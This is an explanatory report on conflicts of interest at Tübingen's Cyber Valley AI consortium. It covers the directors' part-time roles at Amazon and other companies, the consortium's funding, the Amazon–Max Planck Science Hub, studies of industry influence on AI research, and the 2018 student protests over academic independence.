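# Company roles of Cyber Valley scientists and the debate over conflicts of interest

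## Cyber Valley and its scientists' ties to companies

Cyber Valley is a research consortium for artificial intelligence (AI) in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, with its main sites in Tübingen and Stuttgart. The Max Planck Society, Germany's publicly funded organisation for basic research, initiated it in December 2016 with the state, the universities of the two cities and a group of companies. Its scientific centre is the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems (MPI-IS), which has a site in each city. The founders wanted the research to lead to start-ups and industrial uses, so they planned for contact between scientists and companies from the start. Some scientists also took company jobs. Two directors of MPI-IS, Bernhard Schölkopf and Michael J. Black, worked part-time for Amazon for several years while Amazon was a partner of the consortium. Students and local critics asked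 what such ties meant for the independence of public research.

A scientist has a *dual affiliation* when they hold a post at a public research institution and a paid role at a company at the same time. In German employment terms, the company job is secondary employment (*Nebentätigkeit*), subject to the main employer's rules. A dual affiliation can bring a *conflict of interest*, a situation in which a second interest, such as pay or shares, could influence a professional judgement. The conflict exists even if the judgement is unaffected, so pointing one out is not an accusation. In a *conflict of commitment*, outside work competes with the main post for the scientist's time and loyalty. For example, a director who spends one day a week at a company has one day less for doctoral students, even if the director is scrupulous about money.

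Company funding for an institute is separate from scientists' jobs at companies. German universities use the term third-party funding (*Drittmittel*) for research money from outside their core budgets, which can come from a ministry or a company. This funding can create a conflict of interest even if no one holds a second job.

### Who pays for the consortium

Seven companies count as founding partners: Amazon, BMW, Mercedes-Benz (then Daimler), Porsche, Bosch, the car-parts maker ZF Friedrichshafen and the engineering firm IAV. The University of Tübingen's *Cyber Valley* also lists four supporting foundations. The Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, which runs institutes for applied research, joined in 2019, and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology joined in 2025.

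By far the largest published sum comes from the state of Baden-Württemberg. By the end of 2024 it had committed about €433 million to Cyber Valley, on top of basic funding for the universities and institutes, according to its science ministry's written answer to the state parliament, *Beziehungen zwischen dem Cyber Valley und dem Landkreis Böblingen* (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, 2025). Roughly €300 million went into buildings. Much of the rest pays for people and new institutions, including €19 million for professorships, €25 million for the ELLIS Institute Tübingen (a newer AI research institute) and €30 million for the Tübingen AI Center.

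The companies' contributions are small by comparison. The Max Planck Society's *Amazon wants to join Cyber Valley*, published in October 2017, states that Amazon was to give €1.25 million over several years to set up research groups, as the other industrial partners did. Seven companies each giving that amount would contribute €8.75 million, about 2 percent of the state's total.

But the comparison with the total is a little misleading, because the companies' money was for research groups and most of the state's money was for buildings. The state budgeted a total of about €12 million for additional research groups at MPI-IS and the two universities, and the companies' share looks substantial compared with that. Neither comparison includes what companies paid to individual institutes outside the consortium, which in Amazon's case was a considerable amount.

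### The directors' company roles

In October 2017, the Max Planck Society announced that Amazon would join Cyber Valley, open a research centre in Tübingen with 100 jobs, and support MPI-IS with research awards. Schölkopf and Black would support the new centre as "distinguished Amazon scholars". Amazon Scholars work part-time for the company while keeping an academic post. The Society also reported that Amazon had bought Body Labs, a New York company that Black had co-founded.

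| Scientist | Company | Role | Dates | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schölkopf | Amazon | Distinguished Scientist / VP | 2017–2023 | part-time |
| Black | Body Labs | Co-founder, board member, science adviser | 2013–2017 | 20% |
| Black | Amazon | Distinguished Amazon Scholar with a vice-president title; later Amazon Scholar | 2017–December 2021 | 20% |
| Black | Meshcapade | Co-founder; chief scientist from late 2022 | from 2018; sale announced in 2026 | 20% as chief scientist |
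| Black | Epic Games | Vice President of Digital Human Research | listed in November 2026 | not given |

Schölkopf works on machine learning, particularly causality, or how a computer can tell cause from correlation. He has been a director at MPI-IS since 2011. *Curriculum Vitae* (Schölkopf, 2025) describes the Amazon position as part-time but does not give hours or months. He became scientific director of the ELLIS Institute in July 2023, the year the Amazon job ended, so it is unclear whether the two overlapped. Between 1999 and 2001, before he joined the Max Planck Society, he worked at Microsoft Research and at a biotech start-up in New York.

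Black works on computer vision, especially the shape and movement of the human body, and has been a director since January 2011. His company roles are better documented because he has published a conflict-of-interest disclosure on his staff page, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Michael Black*. It covers corporate activity of the preceding five years worth more than $5,000. He lists three side jobs there, at Body Labs, Amazon and Meshcapade, each of which took 20 percent of his time.

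Sources disagree about Black's dates and titles at Amazon. The staff page lists him as a vice president from November 2017 to December 2021. His CV gives a September 2017 start and lists him as "VP Technology – Software Dev" until March 2020, then as an Amazon Scholar until December 2021. Amazon also dates his time as a Scholar from March 2020 to December 2021, which supports the CV's account of the change in role. Black most likely held a vice-president title for about two and a half years and a more ordinary part-time academic role for the remaining 21 months.

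Black's start-up, Body Labs, sold software based on technology it licensed from his own laboratory. According to his CV, his side roles at the company ended in September 2017, the month Amazon bought it and he began a side job at Amazon. His disclosure lists Amazon shares among his financial interests, but he does not say how many he has or how he acquired them.

Black's next company, Meshcapade, was founded in 2018 out of the institute itself and makes digital humans for games, film and fashion. Its technology is based on SMPL, a three-dimensional model of the human body that MPI-IS trained on thousands of body scans. Max Planck Innovation, the Max Planck Society's technology-transfer subsidiary, licensed SMPL commercially and advised the start-up from the beginning. Black held shares in Meshcapade and disclosed the licensing of Max Planck technology that he co-invented. The Society's *Max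 Planck spin-off draws Epic Games to Tübingen* (2026) quotes the head of Max Planck Innovation on the "substantial license revenue" that SMPL had earned for the Society. Because the Society employs Black and profits from the same technology as he does, it is not a wholly disinterested judge of his side business, although the revenue also goes to a public research body.

In February 2026 the American game developer Epic Games announced that it was buying Meshcapade. The companies did not disclose the price, according to heise online's *Video recording animations*. The Society still described Black as a director at that point. By November 2026 Cyber Valley's *Prof. Michael J. Black* listed him as Vice President of Digital Human Research at Epic Games and emeritus director of MPI-IS.

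In his CV, Black also lists three research grants of $20,000 from Intel between 2017 and 2019 and a €50,000 research gift from Meta Reality Labs in December 2021. He describes the corporate research funding as "unrestricted" in his disclosure. This third-party funding did not make him an employee of either company. His company ties predate Cyber Valley. He sat on the advisory boards of the robotics firm Willow Garage until 2013 and the video-search company Videosurf until late 2011, so both appointments overlapped with his first years at MPI-IS.

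### The Amazon arrangement in practice

Both men remained directors at MPI-IS throughout. The Max Planck Society was their main employer and Amazon their second. Their CVs do not list their pay.

Amazon also supported the Max Planck Society with Amazon Research Awards worth €420,000 a year. The Society intended the money for the research of doctoral and postdoctoral researchers at MPI-IS, and it was separate from the directors' Amazon salaries. The directors still benefited from funding for young researchers in their laboratories, even if they received none of it personally. When the Society announced the awards, it did not name departments or give an end date, so it is unclear how much each department received. Black also lists an Amazon Research Award of May 2018 among his own grants, but he misprints the amount, and it is unclear whether the award was part of the €420,000.

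Amazon therefore had three financial links to the same small group of people: it employed the directors part-time, gave awards to their institute and contributed to their consortium. It had also bought Black's start-up, and he held Amazon shares.

These links matter when a director makes decisions that affect Amazon, such as which problems a doctoral student should work on, whether to recommend the student for an Amazon internship, or what terms the institute should ask for in a joint project. In each case the interests of the public employer and the company may well coincide, but they may not, and someone employed by both has a personal reason to want agreement.

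Black initiated Cyber Valley and had been its spokesperson since 2016, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' (MPI-IS) *Michael J. Black elected to the U.S. National Academy of Engineering*. His CV gives more precise dates, listing him as spokesperson and a member of the executive board from February to November 2017 and again from March 2018, with no reason given for the break. From March to November 2018, he was spokesperson for the consortium while also serving as managing director of MPI-IS, its central institute, and holding a vice-president title at one of its paying partners. This is a fairly clear conflict of interest by the definition above, though these documents contain no evidence that it changed any decision.

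Schölkopf's two jobs overlapped mainly in subject matter. In November 2019 Amazon (2019) announced a "Lablet" in Tübingen, a small laboratory for open-ended AI research, with Schölkopf as scientific adviser. Its topics included causality, explainability and fairness. Causality was also a main subject of Schölkopf's department at MPI-IS, so the same idea could plausibly have come from either place. Amazon planned to share the Lablet's work through publications, open-source code and data, and promised its researchers a free choice of topics. If Amazon kept to these plans, there was less reason to fear that it would keep ideas from the public institute to itself. An adviser with two employers would still have to decide how to divide ideas and students between them.

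That same month, the Tübingen city council approved the sale of a plot beside MPI-IS to a developer, who would put up a building for Amazon to lease. Amazon's research centre opened in 2023 with more than 70 staff, according to Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Amazon focuses on AI and computer vision at new research centre*.

### The Science Hub

In May 2022 Amazon and the Max Planck Society expanded their cooperation by setting up a Science Hub in Tübingen, Amazon's first outside the United States. The partners planned for the hub to run for five years, and Amazon provided nearly €700,000 for the first. They published no figures for the later years, but the same amount every year would have totaled about €3.5 million.

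According to the Max Planck Society, the framework agreement for the cooperation makes joint projects easier to set up, cuts paperwork and regulates intellectual property. The Society's announcement did not explain who would own what. The agreement first covered four Max Planck institutes (those for Intelligent Systems, Software Systems, Informatics and Biological Cybernetics) and allowed others to join. It also offered Max Planck scientists part-time jobs at Amazon. Two directors had taken such jobs in 2017, and the agreement made this an official part of the cooperation, open in principle to scientists at all four institutes.

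Amazon also paid for doctoral fellowships. Both partners said there were six when they launched the hub, whereas the Max Planck Society's *Science Hub* gives five in the area of causality. Amazon's published list probably explains the difference, because five of the projects involve its two causality teams in Tübingen and the sixth is about three-dimensional representations. Two of the six paired an Amazon team with the Empirical Inference department at MPI-IS, which Schölkopf directed. He was still working for Amazon at the time, so his second employer was co-supervising and paying for doctoral research in his own department. This is the most direct of the documented overlaps because it connects a named job to named projects.

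Amazon's announcement identified Schölkopf as an "Amazon distinguished scientist" and Black as a former Amazon Scholar. The Max Planck Society's announcement quoted Black, identified as a director at MPI-IS, praising the hub, and named Schölkopf's department as a partner. It mentioned neither man's Amazon role, although the Society had announced both in 2017.

Besides the fellowships, the hub gave money to individual researchers. Cyber Valley's *Amazon and Max Planck Society announce recipients of gift awards* lists four: Senya Polikovsky, Gokhan Serhat and Justus Thies, all of MPI-IS, and Gerard Pons-Moll of the Max Planck Institute for Informatics and the University of Tübingen. Three of the four projects were about clothing: how it presses on the body, how its material behaves, and how to reconstruct both garment and body from a single photograph. These topics are close to the interests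 of Amazon Fashion, which wanted to show customers how clothes would fit. Such gifts do not make the recipients Amazon employees, but they show how a company can draw attention to questions it finds useful without directing anyone's work.

It is uncertain whether the hub was still running in late 2026. Five years from May 2022 would take it to the spring of 2027. The last clear sign of activity is a two-day meeting the partners held in September 2024, half at MPI-IS and half at Amazon's building (Cyber Valley, *Science Hub Research Symposium 2024*, 2024). No extension or early end is on record.

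### Other scientists, and Bosch

Amazon hired other Max Planck scientists. Bernt Schiele, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken, joined its cloud division as a Scholar in April 2021. Rupak Majumdar, scientific director at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, joined another Amazon group that October. Both institutes took part in the Science Hub but do not belong to Cyber Valley. Within Cyber Valley, Timo Bolkart, a research scientist in Black's department, became an Amazon Visiting Academic in June 2021. Amazon gives all three dates in its account of the hub.

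There is much less evidence about the professors and group leaders of the University of Tübingen. Black has been an honorary professor there since 2012, so his company roles count in this group too. Pons-Moll is the other clear case. The Carl Zeiss Foundation endows his professorship, Amazon gave him the research gift, and in 2026 Cyber Valley named him among the five founders of Ontic Labs, a start-up with roots in the university, MPI-IS and the ELLIS Institute. The other founders are Georg Martius, Wieland Brendel, Omid Taheri and Mikel Zhobro. SPRIND, the federal innovation agency, chose the company as one of ten teams in a competition for new kinds of AI model. Founders normally own part of their company, which is a different kind of financial interest from a research gift. It is not known whether any of the five draws a salary from Ontic Labs.

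A short list like this one is weak evidence of how common such ties are. The state's science ministry told the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg in 2025 that university institutes and professors may enter partnerships with companies on their own, and that the ministry receives no systematic reports of these. It does not even count the professors who belong to Cyber Valley. The answer concerned partnerships, not side jobs, for which each employer has its own procedures, but it means that anyone who wants an overview has to assemble one from CVs and press releases.

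Bosch is often mentioned alongside Amazon because both are founding partners of Cyber Valley, but its documented ties are different. It contributed to the consortium on the same terms as the other companies, and it also has a seat in the leadership. Cyber Valley has listed Thomas Kropf, the head of Bosch's corporate research, as a deputy spokesperson. This gives a company manager a role in a public consortium, rather than a public scientist a role in a company. It raises a question about influence over the consortium's direction, but it does not give any scientist a second salary.

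The University of Tübingen describes its Industry-on-Campus professorships as a way to create joint projects with industry between basic and applied research, and the description does not name Bosch or any other company. A professor in such a post may work closely with a company without being on its payroll. Similarly, Bosch employees at the company's research campus in Tübingen do not hold posts at a nearby institute just because they work near it. Neither Schölkopf nor Black lists a job at Bosch. Whether any of the consortium's other scientists also work for Bosch is an open question, and showing that one does would require evidence that names the scientist and gives a date.

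## The case for and against part-time company jobs

Most public arguments for the Tübingen arrangements come from press releases, which present Amazon's funding, research centre and part-time jobs as one package. But an argument for one of these does not necessarily support the others. For example, a fellowship can help a doctoral student whether or not the student's supervisor also works for the company that funds it.

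### Reasons for the arrangements

The most familiar argument for part-time company jobs is that they help public institutes keep researchers. Companies pay more, so a leading scientist may leave for industry. If a part-time company job is enough to prevent that, the institute keeps most of the scientist's time. This argument holds only if the scientist would have left without the part-time job.

Companies were hiring academics away from universities. In *Is the academy too close to Silicon Valley?* (Matthews, 2018), Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, said he lost 10 to 15 people a year to industry from a faculty of about 200, while only about five joined from industry. Companies offered experts on autonomous systems three to five times their university pay.

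Schölkopf made a European version of the argument in February 2020, when Margrethe Vestager of the European Commission visited Tübingen. He said in a Cyber Valley press release (2020) that Europe had to create research conditions that "enable us to attract and keep the world's top minds". He was asking policymakers for support and did not mention company jobs. He had also co-founded ELLIS, a European network for machine-learning research. The 2018 open letter proposing ELLIS, which Jack Clark quoted in his newsletter, called for basic research "independent of industry interests". The brain drain can be used equally to argue for better public jobs or for part-time company jobs.

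Thomas Brox, a professor of computer vision at the University of Freiburg, became an Amazon Scholar in the Tübingen team in January 2020 and gave the role 30 percent of his working time. He said in Amazon Science's *Computer vision researcher Thomas Brox enjoys university and industry roles* (2020) that he had a chance to work with Amazon some years earlier but "didn't want to leave the university altogether". He had therefore stayed in Freiburg without a part-time offer. The Scholar programme seems to have gained Amazon some of his time rather than stopped him from leaving the university, though he might have left later. Schölkopf and Black did not say in the 2017 announcement that they would have left without part-time roles.

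Companies also have data and computing power that universities lack. When the Science Hub opened in 2022, Martin Stratmann, then president of the Max Planck Society, praised the chance to "research AI solutions in the real world on a large scale", which he called particularly rare in Germany. This assumes that some scientific questions need such scale and that an institute cannot reach it alone. Both seem plausible for machine learning. For example, Brox says members of his Freiburg group can apply for Amazon internships and run experiments too large for the university's resources.

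But students can take internships without their professor having a second job, and a joint project can also provide access. The Max Planck Society made the best argument for the job itself in 2022, when it said that part-time work at Amazon would give its scientists "deeper insights into application-related research" and so benefit their academic work. Brox likewise says that he brings a start-up mentality back to Freiburg and can focus his courses on what matters most after graduation. This may well be true, but the evidence is his own statement in an interview on his second employer's website.

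Schölkopf's own argument in 2017 was about training. He said in the Max Planck Society's announcement that support from Amazon and the other partners would help the institute to "provide both science and industry with creative minds". Part of the aim was to train people who would go to companies, so the institute counted some departures to industry as a success, even if it wanted to keep its directors. The training argument supports the funding much better than the jobs, because Amazon could have paid for doctoral students without employing any of their supervisors. It is unclear whether Amazon would have been as generous to an institute whose directors did not work for it.

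Stratmann put more weight on business, hoping in 2017 that Amazon's arrival would help to create "a fruitful environment for business activities" around Stuttgart and Tübingen. This assumes that companies settle near the scientists they want to work with, and that start-ups follow. The directors' jobs have a clearer purpose under this argument, because the two men were to support Amazon's new research centre, though Amazon might have come for the graduates alone. The benefits go mainly to the region, while the institute gives up some of its directors' time. The state of Baden-Württemberg may think that worthwhile. Its minister-president, Winfried Kretschmann, complained in 2020 that Europe lagged behind the United States and China, especially in making money from AI.

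Yet Stratmann also seemed to reject divided employment. "We do not have joint appointments", he told Matthews in July 2018, explaining that the Society wanted to define its own rules and had its own ethics councils. By then, two of his directors had worked part-time for Amazon for several months. He probably meant only arrangements in which two institutions share an employee, whereas a director with secondary employment still works mainly for the Society and under its rules. But most worries about dual affiliation are about the second employer, which such a director also has.

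### The 2018 dispute over dual affiliation

Stratmann's remark came during an argument among machine-learning researchers. That July, Facebook (now Meta) announced that it had hired several professors who would keep their university posts part-time. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist and a professor at New York University, defended this model in a post for Facebook. He wrote that researchers with two affiliations could go on teaching, advising students and publishing, much as many professors of medicine, law and business do. Facebook was also giving millions to the schools it hired from, so that professors could spend less time raising money and more with their students. LeCun had a practical reason too. He told Fortune (2018) that not everyone he wanted to hire was willing to live near a Facebook lab. According to GeekWire, he also told reporters that Facebook took only one or two people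 from each university and was "not too possessive" about intellectual property.

Benjamin Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, replied with David Forsyth and Alexei Efros in the blog post "You Cannot Serve Two Masters". They argued that dual affiliation harms students and holds back research and innovation, according to Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018).

Much of the disagreement was about how professors divided their time. LeCun spent 80 percent of his time at Facebook. Jitendra Malik, who had recently joined from Berkeley, also worked mostly there while still advising Berkeley students. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, suggested an even split. The critics who spoke to Axios thought it would be even better for companies to fund university chairs, fellowships and grants. Malik replied that Facebook's researchers chose their own topics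 and could publish results that made the company look bad.

LeCun's comparison with medicine is weaker than it looks, because a professor of medicine who also treats patients often does so at a university's own teaching hospital, where the two jobs have similar aims. A medical researcher who takes money from a drug company is a closer parallel. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (Hagendorff and Meding, 2020) points to many studies in which physicians reported that financial incentives did not bias them, when in fact they did. This bias can be unconscious, so a scientist who sincerely claims to be independent may still be biased.

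### Which objections apply in Tübingen

The objection about time depends heavily on Facebook's version of the model. Black's 20 percent at Amazon was roughly the reverse of LeCun's split, though Schölkopf's share is unknown. Even a day a week at a company takes time from the academic job, probably from its less visible parts. *Evolving Academia/Industry Relations in Computing Research* (2019) lists some of these, such as mentoring graduate students, connecting them with each other and recruiting new ones. An American department can spread this work over dozens of professors, but a Max Planck director heads a department alone, so nobody of equal rank can easily step in. On the other hand, directors have long-term core funding and no regular teaching load, which leaves them more room for outside work than most professors have. Their core funding also means they have less need of a company to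 spare them from writing grant applications.

LeCun's limit of one or two people per university is also a larger share of a small institute. Two professors would be 1 percent of Moore's faculty at Carnegie Mellon, whereas Amazon hired two of the handful of directors at MPI-IS.

The worry about students applies in both countries. Doctoral students rely on their supervisor for advice, references and often money, so they may find it hard to turn down a project that interests the supervisor's other employer. But they may also welcome the project and the contacts. Outsiders, and perhaps the students themselves, can't easily tell these cases apart. In Tübingen the concern is strongest for the doctoral projects that Schölkopf's department shared with Amazon.

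Anyone who researches the same subject for two employers faces the problem of who owns the ideas. Facebook handled this by being relaxed about its claims, which depends on the company's goodwill. The Max Planck Society addressed it in a 2022 framework agreement with Amazon, but only about five months after Black's job at Amazon had ended. Before then, the directors' individual contracts presumably dealt with the question.

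A Max Planck director can criticise a company more safely than most people, because Amazon could end the side job but not the main one. The academics with company jobs who spoke to Matthews did not feel silenced. Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and chief scientist at Uber, said he would speak out if something did not match his ethical standards. Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London had wondered whether he would lose some freedom at Google's AI company DeepMind, but after a year there he said "so far, so good". Moore, however, speaking as a dean whose school dealt with many companies, said it made no business sense to complain publicly about a company that had merely frustrated him, because there was usually a bigger relationship to protect. An institute that depends on a company's grants could face the same pressure even if none of its scientists worked there, so ending the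 part-time jobs would not remove it.

### Whether company ties change research

Scientists with company ties may also choose different topics, and several studies have looked for signs of this. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares large technology companies, including Amazon, with the tobacco industry, whose research council gave hundreds of millions of dollars to independent investigators. Much of the resulting science was good, but most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. The industry could therefore influence the field by choosing what to fund, without anyone falsifying a result.

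For AI, Abdalla and Abdalla looked at workshops on ethics and fairness at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. From 2015 to 2019, all but one had an organiser with a current or recent tie to a large technology company. The exception featured the heads of AI at four big banks. This shows that the ties were common, but not how they affected the research. Abdalla and Abdalla also do not claim that the companies meant to steer academia, since the tobacco industry's motives came out only through litigation. The tobacco analogy fits Tübingen rather loosely, because tobacco companies had a deadly product to defend, while Amazon has no obvious reason to hide anything about three-dimensional models of clothing.

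Hagendorff and Meding, who worked at the University of Tübingen, searched 10,772 papers from three major machine-learning conferences between 2015 and 2019. The share of papers with both academic and company affiliations rose by about 3.6 percentage points a year. Among purely academic papers, 15 to 20 percent named a company in the acknowledgements. On average, company papers took up two fashionable topics about two years earlier than academic papers did. This could mean that companies set the agenda, or that they hire people who spot good topics early.

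Their method could also miss company ties in Tübingen. The software recognised academic papers by words such as "Planck" and company papers by words such as "Amazon" or "Bosch". If a Max Planck director with an Amazon job listed only the institute, and no co-author listed a company, the paper would count as purely academic.

The closest match to the directors' situation is in a working paper by Daniel Yue, then at Harvard Business School. *I, Google* (Yue, 2023) covers 3,965 AI researchers who worked for a university and a company at the same time, and the 77,847 papers they wrote. Yue's model gives each project idea a scientific value *S* and a value to the company *F*. A university researcher picks the idea with the highest *S*. Company involvement shifts the choice towards ideas with a high *F*, which may be scientifically weaker. But the quality of the finished paper, *Y* = *f*(*S*, *R*),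 also depends on resources *R*, such as data and computing power, and companies often have more of these. If the same idea is best for both science and the company, the researcher gets the resources without giving up any scientific value.

At top AI conferences, papers with company involvement received 115 citations on average, against 38 for the rest. Most of that gap arose because companies hire stronger researchers. To remove this effect, Yue compared papers that the same person wrote with their university team and with their company team. The company papers still received 12 to 44 percent more citations, depending on the statistical model, and were 54 percent more likely to be among the most cited 5 percent. Researchers also did more computer science, engineering and language processing with their company teams, and less interdisciplinary work on problems from medicine, biochemistry and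 physics.

This is fairly good evidence that company resources help research and that company interests redirect it, so it supports both sides. But researchers were free to take different ideas to different teams, so some of the gap may reflect how they sorted their projects. The comparison also uses the university papers as the baseline. If a job at Amazon changed what a director did at the public institute, the baseline would already include that change, and the study would understate the effect that matters most in Tübingen.

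Newer studies look at funding and other industry ties, so they are more relevant to Amazon's research awards than to the directors' jobs. According to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), the industry-funded share of papers at top AI conferences rose from 0.6 percent in 1998 to 9 percent in 2022, despite a decline after 2020. Papers funded by large technology companies had higher citation impact, but were more insular and favoured recent work. Companies may, however, fund groups that were already doing well.

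The clearest sign of a skew in research topics comes from outside AI. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found industry ties in 49 percent of the published research it examined. The ties were especially common in studies of how misinformation is shared and sparse in studies of platform dynamics, which are more likely to reveal harm from the companies' products. Companies may have steered attention towards users, but the pattern would look the same if they had merely backed people who already studied users.

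These averages can't show what happened in two departments in Tübingen. A study could compare each department's papers from before 2017, during the director's time at Amazon and afterwards, with similar departments as a control. If Yue's pattern held, Schölkopf's group would have done less work with physicists and biologists during the Amazon years. But Black had been commercialising models of the human body since 2013, and Schölkopf was already known for work on causality when Amazon hired him. If Amazon chose them because their interests already matched its own, the comparison might show hardly any change. Even a large change would be hard to attribute to Amazon, because all of machine learning changed so much in the same years.

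## What students and local critics said about academic independence

In Tübingen, the directors' second jobs were a minor theme. Protesters there in 2018 and 2019 objected mainly to the companies' place in Cyber Valley, and above all to Amazon's plan for a research centre in the town. They also said a good deal about academic independence, but mostly the independence of the university as a whole.

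### Who the critics were

The Alliance against Cyber Valley (*Bündnis gegen das Cyber Valley*) was the first group to organise. In Berliner Gazette's *NoCyberValley*, it describes itself as a loose group of activists open to anyone interested. It held its first rally on 6 July 2018 "against the sell-out of the city, the university and the knowledge". Christoph Marischka, a political scientist living in Tübingen, described it that year as a small alliance of the peace movement, the left and students. He sat on the board of the Informationsstelle Militarisierung (IMI), a local association that opposes militarisation, and later wrote a book about Cyber Valley.

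Soon after the rally, activists interrupted an event at which Mayor Boris Palmer and Schölkopf were presenting the project, because no critic was on the platform. On 29 November about 200 people demonstrated, and students then occupied a lecture hall in the Kupferbau, the university's central lecture building, until shortly before Christmas. Marischka and Wetzel recount in *Die Produktionsbedingungen Künstlicher Intelligenz* that the occupiers held talks on AI and capitalism, disrupted the re-election of the rector, Bernd Engler, and planted trees on the site intended for Amazon. The university leadership then agreed to a panel discussion, where Engler and two computer science professors argued with the Alliance in front of a packed hall.

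The fzs, an umbrella organisation of German student bodies, supported the occupation, as did the European Students' Union (ESU), which passed a resolution at the request of fzs. No statement from Tübingen's own student council is on record, so it is hard to tell how far the occupiers spoke for other students. Philipp Hennig, a professor of machine learning whose lecture took place in the occupied building, remembers most computer science students as indifferent at first. In *Verkübelt und verkabelt*, Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik (2023), two cultural researchers at the University of Tübingen, describe the active protesters as a fairly small group that still put the subject on the public agenda. They also had the impression that quite a few residents sympathised.

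### Whether public research served company aims

In its call for the July rally, reprinted in Junge Welt's *Dokumentiert* (2018), the Alliance complained of a "close entanglement" of politics, science and industry. Cyber Valley's founders wanted new results to reach commercial use quickly. The Alliance objected that nobody had discussed this in public first, even though the results might also be useful for surveillance.

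Marischka went further in *Ein Ökosystem für disruptive Technologien* (2018), arguing that the state and industry were intervening deeply in the direction of research and teaching by jointly paying for nine research groups and several professorships. He also wrote that large companies now had a say in filling chairs, which outraged students. This second claim is more serious, but he does not explain how the companies influenced appointments. His closest example is a professorship that Bosch endowed with €5.5 million, for work on automatic decision systems that do not discriminate. A company that pays for a chair can certainly influence which subject gets one, but Marischka gives no case in which a company chose the professor.

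Two spokespeople for Cyber Valley replied in the local newspaper, the *Schwäbisches Tagblatt*, later that July. Marischka quotes them as saying that the work was "free basic research, not product or contract research", even though industry helped pay for it. They added that they were not the companies' "extended development department". This answers the charge that companies were ordering results, but the Alliance had objected to quick commercial use, which Cyber Valley advertised on its own website. The two sides mostly agreed about what the consortium was for but disagreed about whether a public university should want it.

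In his 2020 book *Cyber Valley – Unfall des Wissens*, Marischka makes a broader version of the argument, which does not require a company to influence any particular decision. He writes that the Max Planck Society, the rector and the scientists involved already represent the interests of industry. His evidence is that they promote big data as a scientific method and praise machine learning for medicine, care and farming, while companies such as Amazon want to collect more data and make more sectors depend on their services. But a medical researcher may praise machine learning simply because it helps to make sense of genome data. On Marischka's reasoning, it is hard to see how such a researcher could show independence without giving up the method.

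He is more persuasive about Bosch. He observes that part of the local resistance came from personal outrage at the surveillance Amazon stood for, while people still saw Bosch as a friendly local family firm. He thinks both companies face the same economic pressures, and that scientists who promote self-driving cars are carrying out the carmakers' strategies. If he is right, ending the directors' jobs at Amazon would have changed little.

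Universität Tübingen acknowledged the fear of a "sell-out of free research" in its annual report, *Jahresbericht 2018*, but attributed the criticism to widespread fears of rule by machines. It cited a national survey in which only 15 percent of respondents thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks. The survey was about AI in general, so it has little bearing on company influence. Someone unworried by AI could still object to Amazon's part in a public research programme. Many of the protesters' other worries, however, such as surveillance and weapons, were about AI itself. The university also promised a continuing dialogue with the public.

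### Low core funding and private money

The students partly blamed the state for the companies' influence. According to the European Students' Union's *BM75* (2018), they were protesting against "underfunding and prestige projects", and the union itself opposed the "commodification of research and education". Marischka and Wetzel write that the protesters wanted solid core funding so that universities would no longer depend on private money.

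The university agreed with the first half of this argument. In an August 2019 statement on university finance, its Senate referred to the "problem of insufficient core funding" and said that the extra money some universities had won in a national competition did not solve it (Universität Tübingen, 2019).

It is less clear that Tübingen's AI research depended on companies. They contributed much less to Cyber Valley than the state did, and the university's largest new grants in 2018 were also public. The university won three research clusters, one of them in machine learning, worth €126 million over seven years. The federal government was to pay three quarters of this and the state the rest. Any dependence the scientists had was mainly on public bodies that award money by competition.

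The critics' own figures also suggest that the programme did not depend mainly on company money. Marischka wrote in 2018 that industry intended to contribute about as much as the €50 million the state had promised for the first years. His later article with Wetzel put each company's compulsory payment into the research fund at between €1.25 million and €2 million, or at most €14 million for seven companies. Unlike the students, the German peace society DFG-VK complained that the companies contributed hardly anything and would profit from results the public had paid for. The students and DFG-VK could both be right if a small payment buys a lot of influence over a large public programme, but that influence would differ from the dependence the students described.

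Their objection to prestige projects is more convincing. The university's annual report compared the public sums announced for AI with the Apollo programme, and said that they far exceeded anything provided for a single research field in recent decades. Students in a poorly funded subject had reason to resent that, even if none of the money came from Amazon.

### Decisions and secrecy

Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik quote the occupiers as wanting to "take part in decisions instead of merely being informed". Hennig later conceded in Cyber Valley's *2018* (2026), a retrospective on the occupation, that students and townspeople did not know what was happening on the new AI campus. "We had never made an effort to tell them," he says, and it had not occurred to him or his colleagues that anyone would want to know. When he found the building occupied, he invited the protesters to discuss it in front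 of his students, but they seemed unprepared.

Hennig thinks academics should explain themselves in public and in person, including the "often misunderstood administrative details of research funding". This would correct mistakes about who pays for what, but it would not give students a vote, which the occupiers had demanded with very little success.

In the argument about participation, the two sides also meant different things by independence. The Alliance wanted to extend the university's civil clause (*Zivilklausel*), a commitment to peaceful research, to the whole technology park where Cyber Valley was growing. The consortium's spokespeople called such a clause well meant but difficult to interpret in practice and in law. The critics wanted research to be free of companies and more answerable to the public. A scientist who understands academic freedom as the right to choose a topic would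 see such public control as a restriction too.

Palmer was blunter in October 2019, when the Left group on the city council proposed conditions for selling land to Bosch, including a civil clause and a collective wage agreement. He replied that this "would be the immediate end" of Bosch's plan to come, according to the *Schwäbisches Tagblatt*. He added that world-class AI research in Germany was possible only in Tübingen, so the city bore a responsibility for jobs across the country. He may well have been right about Bosch, but the critics had a point about who was in charge if the city couldn't set conditions without losing the company.

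The critics' most specific demand was for openness. In July 2018 the Alliance called for the disclosure of "all plans and structures" of Cyber Valley. The occupiers wanted more transparency about third-party-funded research projects. The version of the resolution in fzs' *Solidarität mit der Besetzung des Kupferbaus in Tübingen*, written with the occupiers' help, also demands "the transparency of all contracts concerning the cooperation with private companies". The same sentence makes clear that the activists did not oppose AI research in general. That sentence is missing from the version ESU published, and neither federation explains why.

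MPI-IS responded six days into the occupation with an online FAQ, *Häufig gestellte Fragen zu Cyber Valley* (2018). This format let the institute choose what to explain, but the students wanted the contracts themselves.

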